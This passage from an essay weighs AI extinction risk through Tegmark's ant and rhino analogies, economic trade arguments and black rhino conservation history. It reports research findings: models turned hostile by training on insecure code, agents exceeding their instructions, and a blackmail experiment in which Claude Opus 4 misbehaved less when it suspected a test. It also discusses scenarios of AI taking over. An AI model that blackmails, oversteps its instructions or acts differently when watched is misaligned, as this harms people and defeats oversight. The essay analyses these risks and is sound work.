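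*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that the training damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes testing this by protecting that ability during harmful training and checking whether the assistant still turns hostile.

The characters aren't very stable, either. Graham and colleagues asked models 175 questions, 20 times each, and used another model to sort the answers into incompatible positions. They chose questions that were clear and mattered enough for a consistent agent to give consistent answers. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, and the model trained on insecure code took about 2.4. When they asked it to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. When they asked about unintended goals, it once answered "I always strive for maximum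 power and influence", and another time said it wanted to make the world a better place.

A different model, trained on harmless-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, often said it was Hitler when asked "Who are you?" It was just as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?"

This looks more like a muddle than a hidden hatred of humanity. But the insecure-code model also got worse at school mathematics, dropping from 94% to 78% on a standard test, so general damage may explain some of its contradictions. A better-made model of this kind might be more consistent.

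Whether the hostility is real matters less once the model can act. An actor playing a poisoner is harmless because the cup contains water, but an AI playing the same part with access to email and a company's servers can do real damage. Tegmark is right that serious harm doesn't require malice, but AI systems may still behave maliciously. In October 2026, ABC News reported a case closer to the dam-builder's. OpenAI said that agents had exceeded their instructions in what might be "benign" over-persistence.

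### Malicious people with obedient machines

AI can also be dangerous because the people using it are malicious. Tegmark told The Hub that some people, such as mass shooters, want to kill as many others as possible, and that many of them would tell a superintelligent AI to do it. The AI could be perfectly obedient in that case; in Tegmark's words, "it's the human being unaligned". The ant example doesn't cover this risk, because nobody in it wants the ants dead. Making AI do whatever its owner says could solve the Midas problem but make this risk worse.

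LeCun answered that people have always had to defend themselves against bad actors with new tools. He said the good people will have more powerful AI because they are more numerous and better funded. He gave the example of social media companies, which already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

Mitchell called bad actors the only plausible route to catastrophe, but she doubted that AI adds a unique threat. She thought society's many layers of institutions and technology would protect it from a sudden shock. According to Video Highlight, she added in the debate that instructions for making weapons are already online.

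LeCun's example favours his argument because a platform can miss some propaganda and still do a decent job. Defenders against an engineered plague may have to stop every attack, however well funded they are. Against Mitchell's point, an expert who can explain why your last attempt failed offers more help than instructions alone. But she is right more broadly that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how an attack would get through every layer of defence, and why it would end humanity rather than cause a large disaster.

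### Handing over control

The remaining route is competition, which needs neither a malicious person nor a rogue machine. Tegmark thinks it is the most obvious of the three and is surprised that people discuss it so little. If AI is better than people at every job, companies that keep their human workers will lose to companies that replace them. Companies with AI chief executives, armies with AI generals and countries with AI governments will likewise beat those led by people. People end up with no control and nothing to offer economically.

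Each machine in this story might do just what its owner asked, so LeCun's plan to build docile machines wouldn't prevent the outcome. Tegmark's anthill analogy doesn't cover this case, because the dam-builder wasn't managing the valley on the ants' behalf.

In 2023, Mitchell told The Hub that she saw no evidence for this scenario. She said that people are a big part of what makes AI work, and that she didn't expect AI to become capable and autonomous enough in the near future to replace everything we do. Agents can now handle many hours' worth of software work, which makes the first steps of Tegmark's story easier to believe, although running a country requires much more than writing software.

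The last step of Tegmark's argument is the weakest. He says it is "pretty obvious" that things could end badly if we are neither needed nor in control. They could, but small children are neither needed by the economy nor in charge of it, and most of them do fine because adults care about them. People who had handed over control would depend on the same kind of care from whoever or whatever was running things.

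## Whether people would stand to AI as ants and rhinos stand to people

People have rarely shown ants or rhinos that kind of care. Whether we should expect similar treatment from AI depends on how alike the cases are.

An argument from analogy infers that two cases alike in some known ways are alike in a further way. It would be a mistake to infer that chocolate is as harmless to your dog as it is to you, even though you are both mammals and eat many of the same foods. Dogs break down one of its ingredients much more slowly than people do, so it can poison them. Dogs also have tails, but that difference doesn't affect whether chocolate harms them. A difference between the cases defeats the argument only if it affects whatever produced the result in the first case.

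Builders really do kill ants without hating them, so the anthill shows that harm doesn't require malice, however much people differ from ants. But Tegmark also uses the ants to suggest what could happen to us, and those differences matter to that comparison. The ants drown because their interests conflict with the builder's plans, the builder has far more power, and the builder is indifferent to them. So a difference between us and ants is reassuring only if it makes a conflict, a large gap in power, or indifference less likely.

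### Ants did not build us

Unlike ants, which had no say in what people are like, people design AI systems and decide whether to run them. LeCun relies heavily on this difference. He told The Hub that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had built one. Engineers later put enormous effort into making jets reliable, and passengers now fly without worrying. He expected developers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them where they could be turned off, and gradually make them smarter. If developers could not make the systems safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it".

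LeCun cited nuclear-powered cars and rockets as a precedent. People seriously considered both in the 1950s, and the US government funded a big rocket project called Orion. By his account, all of this stopped because it was too dangerous. He argued that people don't want dangerous machines, so only someone with bad intentions has an incentive to build them.

But the danger of a nuclear-powered car is obvious, and nobody was making money from one. A company that builds risky AI can profit now, while everyone shares the risk. It can also justify this by saying that a less careful competitor would build the same thing anyway.

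Tegmark thinks this has already happened. He told The Hub that researchers had long advised against connecting powerful systems to the internet or teaching them to code or manipulate people, and that companies had done all three under commercial pressure. In a story in *Life 3.0*, he had people use AI to take over the world in secret, because he couldn't imagine society letting companies openly say they were going to build superhuman AI.

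LeCun's opinion of language models makes his prediction easier to check. In the same interview, he called current models "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years as developers moved to systems that were easier to control. He also doubted that making them bigger would ever produce human-level intelligence. The five years end in the middle of 2028, but so far developers have made language models far more capable and given them more to do. If LeCun is right that these models are unsafe, people are already building the kind of system he said they would abandon.

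The turbojet comparison also assumes that engineers can specify what they are making. Engineers choose the shape of every blade in a jet engine, but developers don't set a language model's goals so directly. They reward the behaviour they want and then test what they get. The models that turned hostile after training on insecure code show that training can change behaviour far outside its subject. Testing is also harder because a language model, unlike a jet engine, can recognise that it is being tested. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved much less often when it wrote that the situation was a test.

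Even so, we have a big advantage over the ants because we build the AI ourselves. The ants couldn't examine candidate dam-builders, retrain the careless ones and choose one that cared about ants. We can try to do something like that with AI, and if it works, the conflict won't arise.

### Trading with ants

When someone suggests that a superintelligence might trade with us instead of killing us, a common answer is that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), writing on the blog of the research project AI Impacts, thinks the usual explanation for why we don't is wrong, because ants could do plenty of things we would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops or just leaving our kitchens.

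Ants would also be cheap to employ. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if they will eat sugar. Grace raises this to $5 because foraging ants usually collect more than they eat. Grace estimates that the colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria every day for that amount. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in about three weeks, or about 70 grams a day, and Grace guesses that the cafeteria's crumbs weigh less than 50 grams. A human cleaner in the US costs around $35 an hour. These are rough guesses, and customers might object to the ants, but the cleaning seems to be worth more than the ants' food would cost.

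We couldn't get this work by force, either. We can kill ants and take their food, but we can't make them sweep. Grace concludes that the real obstacle is communication. We can't tell ants which jobs we want done or that we would give them something in return, and they may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Even a message as simple as "go over there and we won't kill you" would help ants a lot. AI systems can communicate with us, so this obstacle wouldn't apply to them.

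Grace concedes that we may be in a worse position than ants in another respect, because ants can do many things that we can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything that people do. Grace wonders whether AI will want to trade with ants for longer than with us.

Economists have an answer to that worry, called comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI and a person can each spend a day either making chips or doing repairs, with these invented figures:

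| | Chips in a day | Repairs in a day | Chips given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The person does 5 repairs, and the AI pays 1 chip for each. The person now has 5 chips, instead of the 1 that a day of chip-making would have produced. The AI makes 10 chips in the time the repairs would have taken it, and after paying the person it is 5 chips ahead. Both are better off, even though the AI is much better at both jobs.

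But the person has to eat, and growing food takes land. Suppose the AI could cover the person's plot with solar panels and use the electricity to make 40 more chips a day. The person's work saves it only 10 chips a day, even if the AI pays nothing for it. An indifferent AI therefore gains 5 chips a day by trading and 40 by taking the plot, so it takes the plot unless doing so would lose it more than 35. Comparative advantage shows that both sides can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but not that the stronger side does better by trading than by taking what the other has.

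Property rights could change the result. If the person owns the plot and the AI obeys the law, the person can rent it out for up to 40 chips a day and live on the rent, as long as someone still sells food at a price the rent covers. A tenant who earns 5 chips a day from repairs can't outbid the AI and legally loses the land. So the person's safety depends much more on owning something the AI can't or won't seize than on being good at repairs.

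Communication still helps, because people who can talk can make agreements, warn each other and go to court. By Grace's argument, AI systems also have a good reason to keep us around as long as they need people for many jobs. The argument becomes much weaker once they can replace our work for less than it costs to feed us.

### Where human power comes from

The Future of Life Institute, in its version of the ant example, attributes our power over ants to intelligence. Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argues that human ingenuity is only one part of a large system of tools that people have built over time. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who thinks that companies such as the chipmaker Intel are already superhuman intelligences. Intel's teams of people and computers design chips that make the next computers better at designing chips. This feedback has gone on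 for decades without Intel's growth running out of control.

In a critique of an essay by Lukas Gloor, Vinding says that people often confuse cognitive ability with the ability to achieve goals in general, which also depends on technology and culture. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, he argues, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. Smarter people could improve these machines, but he estimates that most already reach 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so nobody could double their efficiency more than a couple of times.

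The ant and rhino examples both fit this view. An unarmed person can't overpower a rhino, and a poacher's rifle depends on the work of miners, chemists and machinists the poacher never met. Building a hydroelectric dam also takes many people. If Vinding is right, a single brilliant machine without factories or allies wouldn't have the power over humanity that humanity has over ants.

His objection is much less reassuring if there are many such machines. Language models start with a good deal of our culture, because developers train them on what people have written. It takes years to teach one person what another knows, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a trained model, each with everything the original learned. The copies can also share notes and code as they work. If accumulated knowledge and cooperation gave people power over other animals, AI systems could gain power over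 people in the same way, and perhaps faster. Cooperation alone isn't enough. Ants cooperate in enormous colonies but can't protect themselves from a flood, because they have no stock of inventions that each generation can add to.

Large groups of AI systems might cooperate badly, especially if their mistakes are as inconsistent as the "hot mess" experiments suggest. But people are inconsistent too, and they still run companies and armies together.

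Vinding also expects physical limits to slow AI progress. He argues that even with a million times as many agents writing software, progress would soon have to wait for hardware and energy. People run the chip factories and power stations, so an AI that depends on these has a reason to keep trading with us, which gives us some protection. But the protection lasts only while people run these facilities, and in the competition Tegmark describes, companies would voluntarily hand the jobs to machines because machines did them better.

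### How the western black rhino died out

In TIME, Tegmark wrote that people exterminated the West African black rhino because they had plans for its habitat and horns. According to Scientific American's *How the Western Black Rhino Went Extinct*, sport hunters killed huge numbers of rhinos in the early twentieth century. Farms then replaced much of their habitat, and farmers saw the animals as pests. From the 1950s, demand for powdered horn in Chinese medicine attracted poachers.

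*Probable extinction of the western black rhino, Diceros bicornis longipes* (Lagrot, Lagrot and Bour, 2007) reports that horn hunters had nearly wiped out the subspecies in central Africa by about 1930, and that it partly recovered after the French colonial administration protected it. By 1980 there were about 110 western black rhinos left in Cameroon and 25 in Chad. By 1997 there were perhaps 10, living so far apart that most had little chance of finding a mate.

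A survey in 2001 confirmed five rhinos. Three years later, a conservation group called Symbiose estimated that there were 31, but its trackers had been faking footprints with pieces of wood and stones because they feared for their jobs. In 2006, Lagrot and colleagues walked more than 2,500 kilometres through northern Cameroon and found no reliable sign of a rhino. They think poachers killed the last ones in the few years after 2003. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) declared the subspecies extinct in 2011.

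In a later genetic study, *Extinctions, genetic erosion and conservation options for the black rhinoceros (Diceros bicornis)*, Moodley, Russo and colleagues (2017) found that the subspecies' historic range extended into southern Kenya, where a handful of individuals survived. If they are right, people wiped out the rhinos of West and Central Africa but not the whole subspecies.

The rhinos' fate was very different from the ants', because poachers set out to find rhinos and kill them. The poachers exploited rhinos deliberately but without malice, since they wanted the horns and would presumably have been happy to get them without killing. The rhino is therefore poor evidence for Tegmark's point about side effects that nobody foresees. It better illustrates the danger that we might have something an AI could use, which seems more likely to be our land or electricity than our bodies.

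The poachers didn't need to kill the rhinos, because a horn grows back if you saw it off properly. Conservationists now remove horns themselves to make rhinos less attractive to poachers. *African and Asian Rhinoceroses* (Ferreira, Baruch-Mordo and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of rhinos covered by dehorning at about 48%. But sawing off a horn safely takes drugs, skill and time. Poachers shoot the rhino because that is quicker and because, in the terms of the anthill calculation, they give the animal no weight.

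The law didn't save the western black rhino either. According to TRAFFIC's *Monitoring rhino horn trade in the post-pandemic landscape*, rhinos have had the strictest listing under the treaty on trade in endangered species since 1975, but poaching has continued despite national and international bans. In Cameroon, Lagrot and colleagues counted signs of poaching, such as snares and camps, along their patrol routes. They found 0.14 signs per kilometre in two national parks, more than twice the 0.063 they found in the trophy-hunting zones. One possible reason is that hunting guides spent months of each year in their zones and had a business to protect. This suggests that a legal title alone may not protect the plot of land in the trade example.

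But people being more powerful than rhinos didn't make the extinction inevitable. Simon Stuart, who chaired the IUCN's Species Survival Commission, said things could have gone very differently if people had carried out the conservation measures that experts suggested (*Africa’s Western black rhino declared extinct*, Los Angeles Times, 2011).

### The rhinos that recovered

People did protect the other black rhinos. The low points below come from Save the Rhino's *Measuring black rhino conservation success*, and the later figures from Ferreira and colleagues.

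| Surviving subspecies | Lowest number | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| South-western | 418 (1984) | 2,597 |
| South-central | 1,202 (1994) | 2,720 |
| Eastern | 483 (1997) | 1,471 |

The black rhino population as a whole reached its low of 2,410 in 1995, according to Mongabay's *West African black rhino may be extinct* (2006), and had recovered to 6,788 by the end of 2024. Kenya's black rhinos fell from about 20,000 to 370 by 1989, according to *Advancing black rhino conservation in Kenya*, and now number more than a thousand. Ferreira and colleagues cite an estimate that without conservation there might have been only 296 black rhinos in Africa in 2022.

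In those decades, enough people cared about rhinos to find the money and guards to protect them, even though the gap in power between people and rhinos stayed as large as before. So a large gap in power doesn't doom the weaker side. The dam example doesn't show this because its builder never considers sparing the ants.

The recovery is less comforting from the rhinos' point of view. Save the Rhino estimates that there were about 100,000 black rhinos around 1900. On that estimate, the population fell by more than 97% before it began to grow again, and it is still only about 7% of its 1900 size. A superintelligence that treated humanity this way would let most of us die before it helped the rest.

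The survivors also depend on people continuing to care about them. Ferreira and colleagues report that if protection stopped, numbers could fall to 3,354 by 2032. Bega (2026) reports in *SA’s rhinos population rises by nearly 5% in 2025* that South Africa's total rhino population grew by nearly 5% in 2025, but that poachers killed 230 rhinos there in the first eight months of 2026.

Some of this care is profitable. Tourists pay to see rhinos, and a licence to hunt one black rhino in Namibia can bring in $170,000 or more. In 2022, the World Bank launched a bond that raised over $150 million for black rhino conservation in South Africa and pays investors according to how fast the population grows. Rhinos therefore cover part of the cost of their care without being able to communicate with anyone, but only because people enjoy having them around. If the orthogonality thesis is right, intelligence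 alone wouldn't make an AI enjoy having us around. Training on human writing might help, since that writing contains a lot of affection for people and some for animals such as rhinos.

Good intentions don't always protect the weaker side. In 2018, conservationists moved six black rhinos from South Africa to Chad, where the western subspecies had once lived. Four of them died within a year, probably because they couldn't get the nutrition they needed.
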